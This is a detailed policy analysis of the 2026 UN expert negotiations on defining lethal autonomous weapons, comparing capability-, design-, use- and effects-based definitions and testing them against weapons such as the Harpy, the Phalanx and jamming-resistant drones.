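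The chair told Panama that he needed the phrase to get consensus. He later offered a definition from criminal law, under which lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. That definition would cover the weapon in Panama's example. Pakistan said it could consider the phrase only if it described the force a system could apply, whatever happened in a particular attack, and only if clause B stayed. Britain suggested putting "can" back so that the two provisions would fit together. With that wording, a system able to use lethal force would still count as one when an army used it to destroy an empty truck.

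With those safeguards, "lethal force" would exclude very little, because most weapons that can destroy a vehicle can also kill its driver. It would probably exclude autonomous radio jammers and drones that catch other drones in nets. A sentry robot that fires rubber bullets is a harder case. Rubber bullets are meant to injure but sometimes kill, so the robot's owner could argue that it does not use lethal force. Switzerland proposed keeping "force" and dropping "lethal", which would have covered the robot. The United States said it could be open-minded about that change.

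By the evening of 31 August the chair was considering only "with lethal force" and "with force". On 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript, he asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25 in the open meeting because it might still change. The next day he said that "is capable of" also applies to "the manner of engagement", so a system does not have to kill anyone to meet the characterization. This met Pakistan's condition that the text should describe what a system can do, whatever the outcome of a particular attack.

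### Targets that people have chosen

The first sentence of clause A keeps a system in the category even if a person has designed or programmed "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second sentence, however, excludes a system if the people responsible for the attack determine its specific target or specific group of targets. Brazil understood the second sentence as a way to exclude fire-and-forget missiles, which armies have had for decades. The US directive uses a similar phrase, "specific target groups", for semi-autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) notes.

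Pakistan objected that armies determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so if "tanks in this valley" counts as a specific group, "the second sentence undoes the first" and the characterization covers very little. Pakistan was most concerned about an army sending a munition to select its own targets from a category of objects over a wide area and a long period. The ICRC likewise feared that a government could read "group of targets" as tanks in general.

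The ICRC wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets", so that people would have to choose each object. The chair refused, saying this would treat every member of the group as an individual target and make the word "group" redundant. Mexico proposed "the specific target or targets", to prevent conflicting interpretations and ensure that the exclusion applied only when people had chosen the targets. Austria and Switzerland liked this version, which resembled wording the chair had suggested in March. Mexico's wording would have removed the ambiguity, but an army that had identified a column of vehicles would have had to show that people had chosen each vehicle.

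Brazil raised a separate problem about time. An operator may choose a particular vehicle and launch a munition that searches for it for hours or days, and civilians may be standing around the vehicle by the time the munition finds it. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile flies for a much shorter time, so the operator has a better idea of the conditions in which it will strike. Ireland agreed that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer and farther a system operates. Brazil therefore proposed that people must also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement" before the exclusion applies.

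The chair's version added "and the moment of engagement". Turkey opposed the addition because, with two conditions instead of one, fewer systems qualify for the exclusion and more fall within the category. Pakistan called the addition the most important improvement in the text. Britain and Singapore objected that nobody can fix the exact moment when a mine, torpedo or long-range missile will strike. Britain suggested "circumstances" instead of "moment", and the United States preferred "the timing of the attack". India asked where the term "circumstances of engagement" came from and what it would mean for a person to determine them.

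The choice between "capable of" and "designed to" matters. Suppose a crew identifies one military truck and launches a drone that may wait up to six hours before attacking it.

| What people must determine besides the target | Does the characterization cover the drone? |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | No, because the crew chose the truck |
| "The moment of engagement" | Yes, because the drone decides when to strike |
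| "The circumstances of engagement" | It depends on how closely the crew specified the conditions for striking |
| "The timing of the attack" | Probably not, because the crew set the six-hour limit |

Bangladesh pointed out that even "moment" might not work, because a commander could claim to have determined it by setting a broad period. A limit on how long a system may search would be easier to check than any of these phrases. India wanted to deal with timing in the section on measures, which already addressed limits on duration and area. That would be reasonable if those limits also applied to systems that clause A excludes, but at present the measures cover only systems that meet the characterization.

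On 4 September the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people responsible for the attack have themselves determined, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". The exclusion does not apply if people give the system only a category and the system decides which objects in it to attack. This explanation answers the main objection from Pakistan and the ICRC, but it does not solve Brazil's problem of the long search. Pakistan had also asked the chair to confirm that people must determine both the target and the moment, but his statement did not mention timing.

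The exclusion also introduces a use-based test into a definition that otherwise depends on function. The same drone falls outside the category when its crew selects a particular truck as the target, but inside it when the crew sends the drone to look for trucks. This test works for rules about attacks, because a commander knows at launch who has chosen the target, but it works badly for rules about developing or buying weapons, which lawyers have to apply before anyone has chosen a target.

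A government could therefore describe a new drone as a weapon for targets that people have selected, even though the drone can also select its own. Outsiders could test the drone's capability, but only the army's mission records would show who chose the target in a given attack, so outsiders would depend on the army's account, as they do with a phosphorus shell. Drafters could reduce this problem by applying the exclusion only to rules on use. Any system able to select targets would then still need a legal review before an army fielded it.

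### Air defence and the cost of being covered

Czechia did not want the characterization to automatically cover defensive systems that have very little time to react, such as missile defences and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at vehicles. Many of these can identify, select and engage targets by themselves. Their crews often cannot select each incoming missile as a target, so the exclusion in clause A would not reliably apply to these systems.

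Other delegates had answered this concern that morning. Pakistan said that the characterization does not by itself prohibit or permit anything, because the rules come later in the text. Chile and France made the same point. Norway thought including ships' close-in guns would do no harm, since they raise no particular concerns about human judgement and control. It also argued that narrowing a broad definition later would be easier than widening a narrow one.

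This reply is correct, but covered systems would still face restrictions. Under the December draft, states should limit the duration, area and number of engagements of these systems, and ensure that people can deactivate them in time. A ship's gun could probably meet those conditions without much change, but an air defence battery that stays switched on for months would less easily meet a limit on duration. Governments may also fear that covered systems are more likely to be banned later. Sri Lanka, for example, wanted the characterization linked directly to clear prohibitions, including an unconditional ban on systems that target people.

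Clause C offers a solution because it allows states to exclude particular types of system later. The Ottawa negotiators dealt with a similar worry by naming anti-handling devices instead of keeping the vague word "primarily". A narrow exception for systems that intercept incoming munitions would address most of Czechia's concerns. The exception should not cover every use of an air defence weapon, since a gun that can hit a missile may also be able to fire at people.

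### How much the chair's statement counts

The chair read out his understanding on 4 September and invited comments, and no government disputed it. Only Turkey spoke, saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25 but recording its own understanding that the characterization was descriptive and did not prejudge any future understanding. The chair then asked delegates to "stop the clock" and return at 7.30 that evening to adopt the report. He later gave the date of adoption as Friday 4 September, while AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on the Saturday.

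The statement does not bind later negotiators. Paragraph 25 is a working characterization in an expert report, and the chair was only explaining the text. According to the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, when he presented the report to the committee preparing for the November conference, he said the group had recommended endorsing its work "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A government can therefore propose "designed to" again without breaking any commitment.

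If states adopt a treaty with the same words, the chair's statement could become useful evidence of what those words mean. Lawyers interpret a treaty first by its wording, context and purpose, and may consult the negotiating record to confirm a reading or resolve an ambiguity. The statement would be good evidence because in it the chair addresses the disputed point directly and notes that the group did not adopt the alternative. It would lose much of its value if negotiators changed the wording.

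The landmine negotiations show that a government's silence in a meeting does not prove that it agrees. By Human Rights Watch's account, no government in Oslo objected to Australia's reading of the landmine treaty, yet Britain and France later rejected it. The chair's statement is better documented, but a government could still argue that it accepted only the text of the report.

The blinding laser protocol offers a more secure model, because its negotiators wrote the agreed meaning of "specifically designed" into the article. The next drafters could do the same by adding to paragraph 25 that a system qualifies whatever purpose its makers designed it for. Any government that objected would then have to say so before the text was final.

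### The mandate for 2027 and 2028

Governments disagreed about what to do with the report. Austria told the preparatory committee that the report fell well below its expectations, and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. It still wanted the agreed elements to be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions, and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

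In October, Peru's ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty and complete a draft protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reported that the plan allowed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the two years. A group of seven countries had wanted a draft in 2027, after twenty-five days of talks. Midway through the November conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

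That was a majority of the convention's 128 parties even if a few of the 98 were observers, but the conference decides by consensus. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules. On 20 November they instead told the expert group to keep developing an instrument until 2028. They asked the group to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

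This gives supporters and opponents of "capable of" two more years to argue over the wording. The group works by consensus, so either side can block a new formula. The recommendation on legal form also requires consensus, so the group could finish the text in 2028 and still not agree on whether it should be legally binding.

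## Borderline weapons tested against the rival definitions

The choice between "designed to" and "capable of" changes the classification of only some weapons. Six examples show where it matters. They include guns and missiles that armed forces have owned for decades, drones whose software an army can quickly replace, and a network in which no single machine does the whole job.

### From launch to impact

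The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes how it works. The crew launches it into a defined area without choosing a particular radar. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares any it detects with a library of known hostile signatures, and attacks a matching radar without human confirmation.

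The Phalanx is the US Navy's close-in gun for shooting down missiles. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have adopted it. It needs no operator input during an engagement, even to check whether it has destroyed the target.

A homing missile also uses sensors to find its target, but the crew may have already chosen that target. The American AGM-88 flies towards the emissions of a radar that the crew identified before firing. On Sari's account, its sensor makes the missile more accurate but does not select the target. The Harpy also finds radars by their emissions, but differs from the AGM-88 because no person has picked the radar it attacks.

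In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and manufacturers have responded with software that can finish an attack without the pilot. The pilot marks a vehicle on the video screen, and if the link fails, the software keeps the vehicle in view and steers the drone into it. A simple version can follow only the object the pilot marked. A more advanced one could carry a target profile of military lorries and search for another lorry if it lost the first. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, reports broad use of increasingly autonomous systems in many roles in the war.

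Other drones become autonomous after delivery. Suppose an army owns an armed drone with a camera, a radio and a computer. At first its software only transmits video and carries out the pilot's commands. Then the army installs an update that lets the drone recognise vehicles and attack them without instructions.

In a network, separate machines share the tasks of finding, selecting and striking a target. A surveillance drone might spot a vehicle, a program at headquarters might classify it and assign a weapon, and a launcher many kilometres away might fire. The American company Anduril describes its Lattice software as connecting "thousands of sensors and effectors", meaning weapons and other devices that act on a target. Sari treats Lattice as decision support because a person still decides whether to attack. If an army removed that person, the network as a whole would select and strike targets.

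### Results

The table applies four tests to these weapons. The "primarily designed" and "designed" tests would limit a treaty to weapons whose makers meant them to select and engage targets autonomously. The "capable" test uses the GGE's 2026 wording, including its exclusion for specific targets that people have determined. Under the "used" test, a weapon counts only if it selects its own target in a particular attack.

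| Weapon | Primarily designed | Designed | Capable | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy sent to search an area | Inside | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Phalanx | Probably inside | Inside | Inside | Depends on the mode |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Outside | Probably outside | Outside | Outside |
| Drone that finishes an attack after losing its link | Outside | Disputed | Depends on whether it can switch targets | Disputed |
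| Piloted drone after a targeting update | Probably outside | Disputed | Inside, unless the pilot chooses the target | Depends on the mode |
| Network of sensors, software and launchers | Disputed | Disputed | Inside if it can fire without approval | Depends on approval |

The Harpy is the easy case because it mainly works by searching for its own targets, but Britain's 2018 position would exclude it. Sari reports that Britain thought the Phalanx could detect a target using parameters set by a controller, but could not select one by its own reasoning. The Harpy also compares its readings with a list that people wrote, so by that standard it does not select targets either. The GGE's text avoids this exclusion because a system stays in the category even if people have set the characteristics of its targets.

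The Phalanx only "probably" meets a "primarily designed" test because its owner could say that its main purpose is to protect a ship and that autonomy is only the means. Armies defend phosphorus smoke shells in a similar way, and the makers of those shells may not want to set anything on fire. The argument is weaker for the Phalanx because its makers did want it to choose targets, since a sailor might be too slow. If the gun also has a mode in which a sailor approves each engagement, the owner can claim that this mode is the primary one. Under a use-based test, the result depends on the mode, so the gun may be covered during a missile attack but not on an ordinary day.

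Homing missiles are a doubtful case under "designed" because of their settings. Sari notes that a crew can widen these so that the missile may acquire any target of a given class within a search area. The missile then works much like a Harpy, and engineers who provided that setting arguably designed it to select targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* goes further and counts anti-radiation missiles, such as the AGM-88, as covered by the usual "capable of" definitions. Sari's contrary result depends on the crew having already identified the radar, and the 2026 exclusion gives the same result for that firing.

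### A drone that loses its link

The drone that finishes an attack alone is harder to classify because "identify" has several meanings. Sari found five in the GGE's debates, including confirming that an object is the intended target and matching an object to a stored profile. Software that follows only the marked lorry confirms the intended target but does not choose between lorries, so it does not meet the "capable" test even without the exclusion.

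Suppose that trees hide the lorry and the drone finds a similar one fifty metres away. If the software can match the second lorry to a profile and attack it, the drone is capable of selecting a target. Its owner could still rely on the exclusion by saying that the pilot determined the specific target before the link failed, but the pilot chose only the first lorry. At launch, the commander cannot know whether the drone will hit that lorry or another one. It is therefore safer to read the exclusion as applying only to drones that cannot switch targets.

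If the definition uses the word "designed", the manufacturer can say that it built the software to complete a pilot's attack, while critics can point to the code that finds a substitute target. The use-based test is also in dispute, because nobody can stop the drone in the last seconds, and some people would call that autonomous use even if it hits the marked lorry. This is a loss of control rather than target selection, so drafters who want to restrict such attacks should write a rule about control after launch instead of stretching the word "select".

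### Weapons with more than one designer

A software update raises the question of whose design counts. The company that built the airframe may never have intended the drone to choose targets, even though the programmers who wrote the update did. If the army wrote the update itself, the manufacturer's papers would be accurate but wouldn't show the update's purpose. Canada's landmine law deals with a similar problem by covering mines that someone has "altered" to be exploded by a person. A treaty on autonomous weapons could borrow that word to bring the updated drone under a "designed" definition. The drone would probably still fall outside a "primarily designed" definition for as long as pilots flew most of its missions.

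Design documents may be even less helpful when the weapon is a network. The radar's makers designed it to detect vehicles, the missile's makers designed it to reach coordinates, and the software company may have designed its program to advise officers, so each can truthfully deny having designed an autonomous weapon. The army designed the combination by connecting the parts, but it may have done so over several years without ever writing down a purpose for the whole.

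Military definitions of a weapon system are wide enough to cover such a network. Sari quotes French doctrine, which describes a weapon system as "a combination of interconnected equipment", and explains that either the weapon or its other components may perform the autonomous functions. It is less clear whether the network qualifies if an officer must approve each strike, because it then does not complete the task alone. Some delegations feared that an army could avoid the category by having someone rubber-stamp whatever the machine proposed. Sari calls this a valid concern and recommends looking at which targeting tasks people perform and which they delegate. That is a better guide than whether someone approves each strike, although it takes more judgement to apply.

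### Autonomy as a secondary feature

The parallel with white phosphorus is closest when a manufacturer sells a drone as operator-controlled and describes its autonomous mode as secondary. The manufacturer might promise in its brochure that a person will approve every strike, but describe an emergency mode in an appendix to the manual. In that mode, if jamming cuts the link for more than ten seconds, the drone searches a preset area for military vehicles and attacks the first one that matches its target profile.

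Under a "primarily designed" test, the manufacturer could use the same defence as the owner of an M825 smoke shell. It could argue that it designed the drone mainly for attacks that a pilot controls and included the emergency mode only in case something goes wrong. An exemption for "incidental" autonomous functions, modelled on the smoke exclusion in Protocol III, would give it a second defence.

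In a heavily jammed area, however, the emergency could be routine. If an army launched a hundred of these drones and lost the link to seventy before they struck, up to seventy would be searching for their own targets. The manufacturer's account of what it primarily designed the drone to do could still be true, but, as with the phosphorus missions in Fallujah, an outsider could learn little from that original purpose about how soldiers were using the weapon.

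"Designed to" works better for this drone than for the smoke shell. Somebody deliberately wrote the emergency mode and presumably tested it, so the manufacturer can't dismiss it as an unwanted by-product. A better defence would be to describe the mode as a way of completing the operator's mission. If the pilot had approved an attack on vehicles in the area before losing contact, the manufacturer could even claim that the pilot had selected them. That claim fails under the GGE chair's explanation in September 2026, because choosing a category and leaving the system to pick objects within it does not satisfy the exclusion.

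The drone is easier to regulate than the smoke shell because it can still attack without its emergency targeting mode. An army could delete the mode, or limit the software to following the object the pilot marked, so a broad definition would not force it to give up the whole drone. The loss would still be considerable for an army whose links often fail, because the drones would be least useful where jamming was worst.

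### Locked modes and software updates

A definition based on capability avoids arguments about the manufacturer's purpose, but drafters have to decide what preparation a system can need and still count as capable. The table shows five versions of the same armed drone. The answers assume that "is capable of" refers to the drone in its present condition, the natural meaning of the present tense.

| Autonomous targeting software | What the army must do to use it | Is the drone capable? |
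|---|---|---|
| Installed and switched on | Nothing | Yes |
| Installed but switched off | Change a setting | Yes |
| Installed but locked | Obtain a code from headquarters | Disputed |
| Written but not installed | Load an update | Probably not |
| Not yet written | Develop and test it | No |

A drone should count as an autonomous weapon if its crew can switch on an autonomous mode. Otherwise an army could keep every drone outside the category by turning the mode off before an inspection. A locked mode is a less certain case, but the better answer is that the drone is still capable of operating autonomously. Its owner can object that the crew cannot use the mode, and that counting it would punish the army for adding a safeguard. The lock, though, controls who may use the mode without removing it. The engineering is complete, and a commander who wanted to use the mode would need only permission.

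The uninstalled update is the hardest case. A treaty that counted every update an army might load could cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a powerful enough computer, based on software that might not have been written yet. But ignoring uninstalled updates would allow an army to own ten thousand piloted drones, keep the targeting software on a server, and convert them all in the first days of a war.

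The importance of this gap depends on the rule attached to the definition. The gap is small for a rule on attacks, because an army has to install the targeting software before using it, and the drone is then capable of autonomous targeting. A ban on developing or stockpiling autonomous weapons would be much easier to evade. Drafters could address this by covering the software as well as the drone, so that an army holding both would already possess the prohibited combination. They would have to limit the rule to software adapted for weapons, since programs that recognise lorries also have civilian uses.

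Another solution is to treat an update that adds or widens autonomous targeting as a new weapon for the purpose of legal review. An army would then have to review the updated drone before using it, even if its lawyers had approved the original. Paragraph 37 of the GGE's report concerns legal reviews, but Turkey said each state would conduct them according to its own obligations, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Two armies could therefore install the same update and review it under different rules, unless a treaty set a common one.

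Engineers can also make a drone's inability to attack without a pilot harder to reverse. They could build the drone so that its warhead arms only when a physically separate circuit receives a pilot's command. Loading new targeting software would not bypass that circuit, and an inspector could check that the circuit was there. But an army that accepted the circuit would give up the ability to strike after the drone loses its link to the pilot, which jamming has made attractive.

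### Evidence of purpose

An inspector applying either of the design tests would want to see requirements, contracts, test plans and sales material. The UNODA programme for the GGE's March 2026 session describes procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people and machines will interact. A contract requiring a drone to attack after losing its communications link would be strong evidence that the manufacturer designed it to do so. Payments for testing that mode would be further evidence that the army wanted it.

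These papers are hard to rewrite afterwards if the army, the manufacturer and its suppliers all hold dated copies, but much easier to word favourably at the start. Once a treaty used the phrase "primarily designed", lawyers could ask engineers to call autonomous attack a "backup" or a "continuity function" in every document. The papers would be genuine, but an inspector would learn very little from them about what the drone could do.

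An inspector would also have to obtain the papers. The CCW has no inspectors, and governments guard weapons files closely. Turkey stated on 4 September that nothing in the GGE's report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. A treaty could still require armies to keep the papers and show them to their own courts or parliament. This would make falsifying them riskier without revealing them to rivals.

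### Testing what a system can do

Engineers could test the drone with the emergency mode by taking a captured or borrowed one, replacing the explosive with a harmless weight, parking a suitable vehicle in the search area, and cutting the radio link. If the drone then attacked the vehicle, the test would show that it can attack without the link, regardless of how the brochure describes it.

A test in which nothing happens proves much less, because the mode may be locked or the system may be set to detect something else. An inspector who switched on an ordinary radar near a Harpy might get no response because the signal was missing from the library of hostile signatures. To rule this out, the inspector would need that library, which an army would be reluctant to reveal because an enemy could use it to avoid attack.

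Access to the code would help an inspector, since it could reveal a hidden mode or show that the approval step was only a setting. But much recognition software learns from examples, so an engineer cannot tell from the code exactly which vehicles the software will mistake for tanks. The inspector would also need to run the software on many images and check that the source code produces the program on the drone, since the two can differ.

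Settings are the easiest evidence to alter, because a crew may be able to change them in seconds and change them back after the inspection. Software takes longer to replace but can be altered just as completely. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the installed program, a short value calculated from the file that would almost certainly differ after any alteration. Comparing fingerprints on a later visit would show whether the installed program was different, but not what the new version did or whether the army had run another version between visits and then restored the original.

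An inspector would have to test the connections in a network, because each radar, program and missile might appear harmless alone. Engineers could feed a simulated target into the sensors and see whether a firing order reached a disabled launcher without anyone approving it. The army could reconnect the network differently the next day, so the result would be of little use without a record of the configuration tested.

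### Proving how someone used a weapon

The great advantage of evidence of actual use is that it concerns the attack that did the harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the principle of distinction concerns how weapons are used, and that the same autonomous weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. That is a good reason to investigate particular attacks, but it is less useful for designing a treaty meant to stop armies from acquiring certain weapons.

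Reports of an attack can also omit the facts needed to classify a weapon. In March 2020, forces in Libya reportedly used Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating fighters, and a UN panel of experts credited the munition with a "fire, forget and find" capability. That phrase describes what the munition could do, not whether a person had picked the target in any particular attack. Sari similarly observes that the panel's account does not show the munition carrying out the whole targeting process on board.

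A detailed log could settle such cases by recording the software version, the mode, every change of setting, the target the pilot marked and the object the software finally matched. This evidence is hardest to obtain when a drone loses its link, because the ground station stops receiving data just as the drone starts acting alone, and the explosion may destroy the only remaining record. An investigator might have only the last video frame before the jamming and a burned-out lorry that may or may not be the one in the picture.

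Engineers could put protected memory in the drone, although it would add weight and cost to a weapon that armies want to make cheaply. For reusable drones and networks, the army could send a copy of each log to a separate office as soon as it was available, so anyone who later edited the original would have to change the copy too. Digital signatures would reveal many alterations, but they would not stop an army from switching off the recorder or writing software that recorded the wrong mode.

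Logs can also be accurate but misleading. Suppose an officer at headquarters approved sixty strikes in two minutes. The log would show sixty human decisions, but at two seconds each the officer could hardly have examined the targets. An investigator should compare the approvals with the time and information the officer had, and check how often the officer rejected the machine's proposals. A very low rejection rate would be suspicious but would not prove anything, since the proposals might have been good.

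Paragraph 39(c) of the GGE's draft report could improve these records. According to the ICRC's August 2026 paper, it would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. But those requirements would apply only to systems within the characterization, so an army that considered its drone operator-controlled could say it had no duty to keep the logs that might prove otherwise. Drafters could avoid this circularity by requiring logs for every armed system with software that can recognise or track targets, including those whose owners rely on the exclusion.

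The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people covers weapons "designed or used" for that purpose, so an investigator could prove either design or use. Either the design papers or an attack log might be enough if the other were missing. But a drone with a locked mode for attacking people could still fall outside the ban if its makers' papers mentioned only vehicles and no army had yet unlocked the mode. Adding "capable of" would cover that drone, and a test could then reveal the mode before anyone used it.

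## Rules based on the effects of autonomous weapons

Campaigners could propose defining incendiary weapons by their effects because those effects can be measured. A laboratory can time how long a felt wedge from an M825 shell burns, for example. Autonomy has no comparable effect to measure. Suppose two drones carry identical warheads, but a pilot picks the target of one and software picks the target of the other. If each hits a lorry, the wreckage and the injuries look the same.

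Autonomy changes which objects a weapon hits over many attacks, and how much the commander knows beforehand. Suppose a piloted drone hits the wrong vehicle in six attacks out of a hundred, and an autonomous one in four. That difference, which here favours the autonomous drone, is an effect of autonomy, but nobody could see it in a single attack, and the next software update might reverse it. A treaty that defined autonomous weapons by their mistakes would also leave out the accurate ones. Every owner would then claim that its drones were accurate, and usually only the owner would have the data to check.

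The wording proposed for Protocol III, which classifies a munition by the effect it "tends to" have, would not help define autonomous weapons. It suits phosphorus, which burns people wherever it lands. An autonomous drone has no typical effect that drafters could write into a definition, because whether it hits the wrong vehicle depends on its software, its settings and the traffic that day.

### Three possible effects

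Harm to civilians does not work as a definition of autonomous weapons. It would include ordinary artillery, which kills civilians, and could exclude a Phalanx that shoots down a missile over open sea and may never hurt a civilian. It works better as the basis of a rule for weapons that a function-based definition already covers. The ICRC, for example, wants states to allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A commander can apply that rule before launch without estimating how many people might die.

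A definition based on effects that the user cannot predict or limit would be closer to what worries people about autonomy. But it would cover some incendiary weapons, because fire in a town is also hard to predict or limit, as Indonesia pointed out in 1977. It would also exclude the most reliable autonomous weapons. Predictability also depends partly on the user. A crew that has trained with a drone for months may know what it will do, while a new crew with an identical drone does not. A rule on use should treat those crews differently, but a definition should not put identical drones in different categories.

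Force applied to people on the basis of sensor data works as a definition, although it is not really an effect. Suppose one drone attacks a tank that matches its target profile and kills the crew, while another attacks a soldier whose shape and body heat match a profile of a person. Both kill people, but only the second reacts to a person. Anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines differ in the same way. An inspector could test whether a drone attacks a heated dummy. Drafters could therefore define anti-personnel weapons as a subset of autonomous weapons and ban them.

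### Nunn's "functional, effects-based drafting"

In a 2026 article for the Lieber Institute, Natalie Nunn concludes from problems with the phrase "primarily designed" that "functional, effects-based drafting" holds up better than drafting by category. On this view, a rule should depend on what a system "is permitted to do", regardless of what its owner calls it.

Protocol III is good evidence against defining weapons by purpose, but it does not show whether to define them by function or effect instead. Either definition would cover the M825, but the two give different results for autonomous weapons.

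| Event | Did the weapon select its target? | Did it harm civilians? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun shoots down a missile over open sea | Yes | No |
| A pilot mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and attacks it | No | Yes |
| A drone's software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and attacks it | Yes | Yes |

A function-based definition covers the ship's gun and the autonomous drone, while one based on civilian harm covers both attacks on buses but not the gun.

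Nunn asks states to define a "prohibited effect", which is "autonomous selection and engagement of human targets without meaningful human control". This is a function, limited to human targets and combined with a standard of control. It is not an effect, because a person who is hit suffers the same wound whether or not anyone had meaningful control. Nunn also wants to regulate systems that operate over wide areas and long periods, or that rely on general target profiles where attackers can foresee that civilians will be present. Those are conditions of use, so they belong in the rules rather than the definition.

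Nunn's advice is sound if function defines the category and expected effects shape the rules. But the word "permitted" is a weakness. An army needs only a single order to change what a drone is permitted to do, so a definition that used the word might leave out a drone if headquarters had locked its autonomous mode.

### The Red Cross proposals

For weapons that meet its function-based definition, the ICRC proposes two bans, and limits on whatever the bans leave.

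One ban would cover unpredictable systems, whose design or manner of use means the user cannot "understand, predict and explain" how they work and what they will do. Users would have to know how the sensors work, what the target profile includes, and what could go wrong where they plan to use the weapon. The ICRC compares using a weapon without that knowledge to blind firing. Its examples of unpredictable systems are swarms whose members may behave together in ways nobody programmed, and weapons that incorporate machine learning.

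"Machine learning" is too broad a label here. Engineers train much target-recognition software before launch and then leave it fixed, so they can at least measure its error rate. The ICRC is more worried about software whose behaviour can change after an attack begins, and drafters would do better to name that feature.

The other ban would cover autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The ICRC's main legal reason is that whether an attacker may shoot someone depends on context that sensors interpret poorly. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to raise it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Canada and the United States, among others, treat it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A wounded soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. The ICRC also considers such weapons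 ethically unacceptable.

The words "or used" address a weakness in definitions based on design purpose. Suppose a company builds a drone to attack vehicles and lists no other purpose in its design papers, but a military unit then loads a target profile of human shapes. If the ban covered only drones "designed" to attack people, the army could cite those papers in its defence. Adding "or used" makes the attack unlawful regardless of the documented purpose. The word "designed" is still useful because it lets lawyers stop an army from buying a drone meant for attacking people before anyone has used it.

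Some existing weapons rules set a precedent for protecting people more strictly than objects. States banned anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, and the law forbids using bullets that explode inside the human body but not using explosive ammunition against armour. The ICRC points out that these bans did not stop armies from developing similar weapons for use against equipment.

The ICRC wants limits on how long the remaining autonomous weapons operate, over what area, and how many targets they may engage. A person should be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off as far as feasible, and otherwise the weapon should destroy or disable itself. Targets should be military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A farmhouse from which soldiers are firing is a military objective only by use, and stops being one when they leave.

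These limits resemble what armies mostly do already, which makes them easier to accept for existing systems than they first appear. According to the ICRC, armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons. But the ICRC also reports that armies are moving towards using them against more kinds of target and in more places, so the limits would restrict future weapons more than present ones.

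### The draft UN prohibition

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS also has a ban based on effects. It prohibits using these systems if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". Unlike the ICRC's version, it does not require anyone to be able to explain the system.

Suppose a drone's software is opaque, but long testing shows that it picks the wrong vehicle once in 500 attempts. A commander can anticipate that error rate, so the drone might pass the UN test, but it could fail the ICRC's because nobody can explain why it makes a particular mistake. An army could reasonably say that a low error rate protects civilians better than a good explanation does. But without knowing what causes the mistakes, the army can't be sure that the rate will stay the same in a different landscape or against an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

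The draft's ban also applies only to use. A separate paragraph requires states to refrain from making or acquiring systems that "cannot be used in compliance with IHL", apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. Almost any autonomous weapon could be used lawfully somewhere, for instance against a warship far from land, so this paragraph would rule out few of them.

The draft does not ban targeting people. It says that states "should" restrict these systems to "military objects". Taken literally, that phrase excludes people, but "should" makes the restriction a recommendation.

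According to the United Nations transcript of the September discussion of the characterization, the chair described clause B as "based on the effects of the system". The clause stops owners from avoiding coverage by pointing to a harmless result, but it does not define systems by the harm they cause.

States may still drop either ban. Løvold calls the report the group adopted in September "heavily watered-down", although Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. Løvold reports that Russia objected at the November conference to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in the new mandate, and the final version omits them.

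### Objections to effects rules

Sceptics can say that a ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable effects only restates existing law, which already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. Some governments want only a restatement. Turkey said on 4 September that the report's "must" provisions reflect existing obligations, and that its references to human judgment and control set no standard beyond existing IHL. In November, according to Løvold, delegates discussed wording under which a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law.

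The ICRC replies that governments disagree about what existing law requires for autonomous weapons, so a written rule would give armies and manufacturers more certainty. This is a good argument for specific rules but gives little support to the December draft, because a ban that ends "as required by IHL" still depends on the disputed law. The ICRC's limits go further than general law, which allows an army to attack the farmhouse while soldiers are firing from it, and to attack near civilians if the expected harm is not excessive. States have added specific rules of this kind before. In 1907 they agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the navy that laid them lost control of them, which left less to captains' judgment.

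Another objection is that effects become known only after someone has been hurt. This is a fair objection to defining weapons by their effects, but a rule about predictability applies before launch. The ICRC argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, so the commander must assess every possible strike at that point. Lawyers reviewing a new weapon can make the same assessment before an army buys it.

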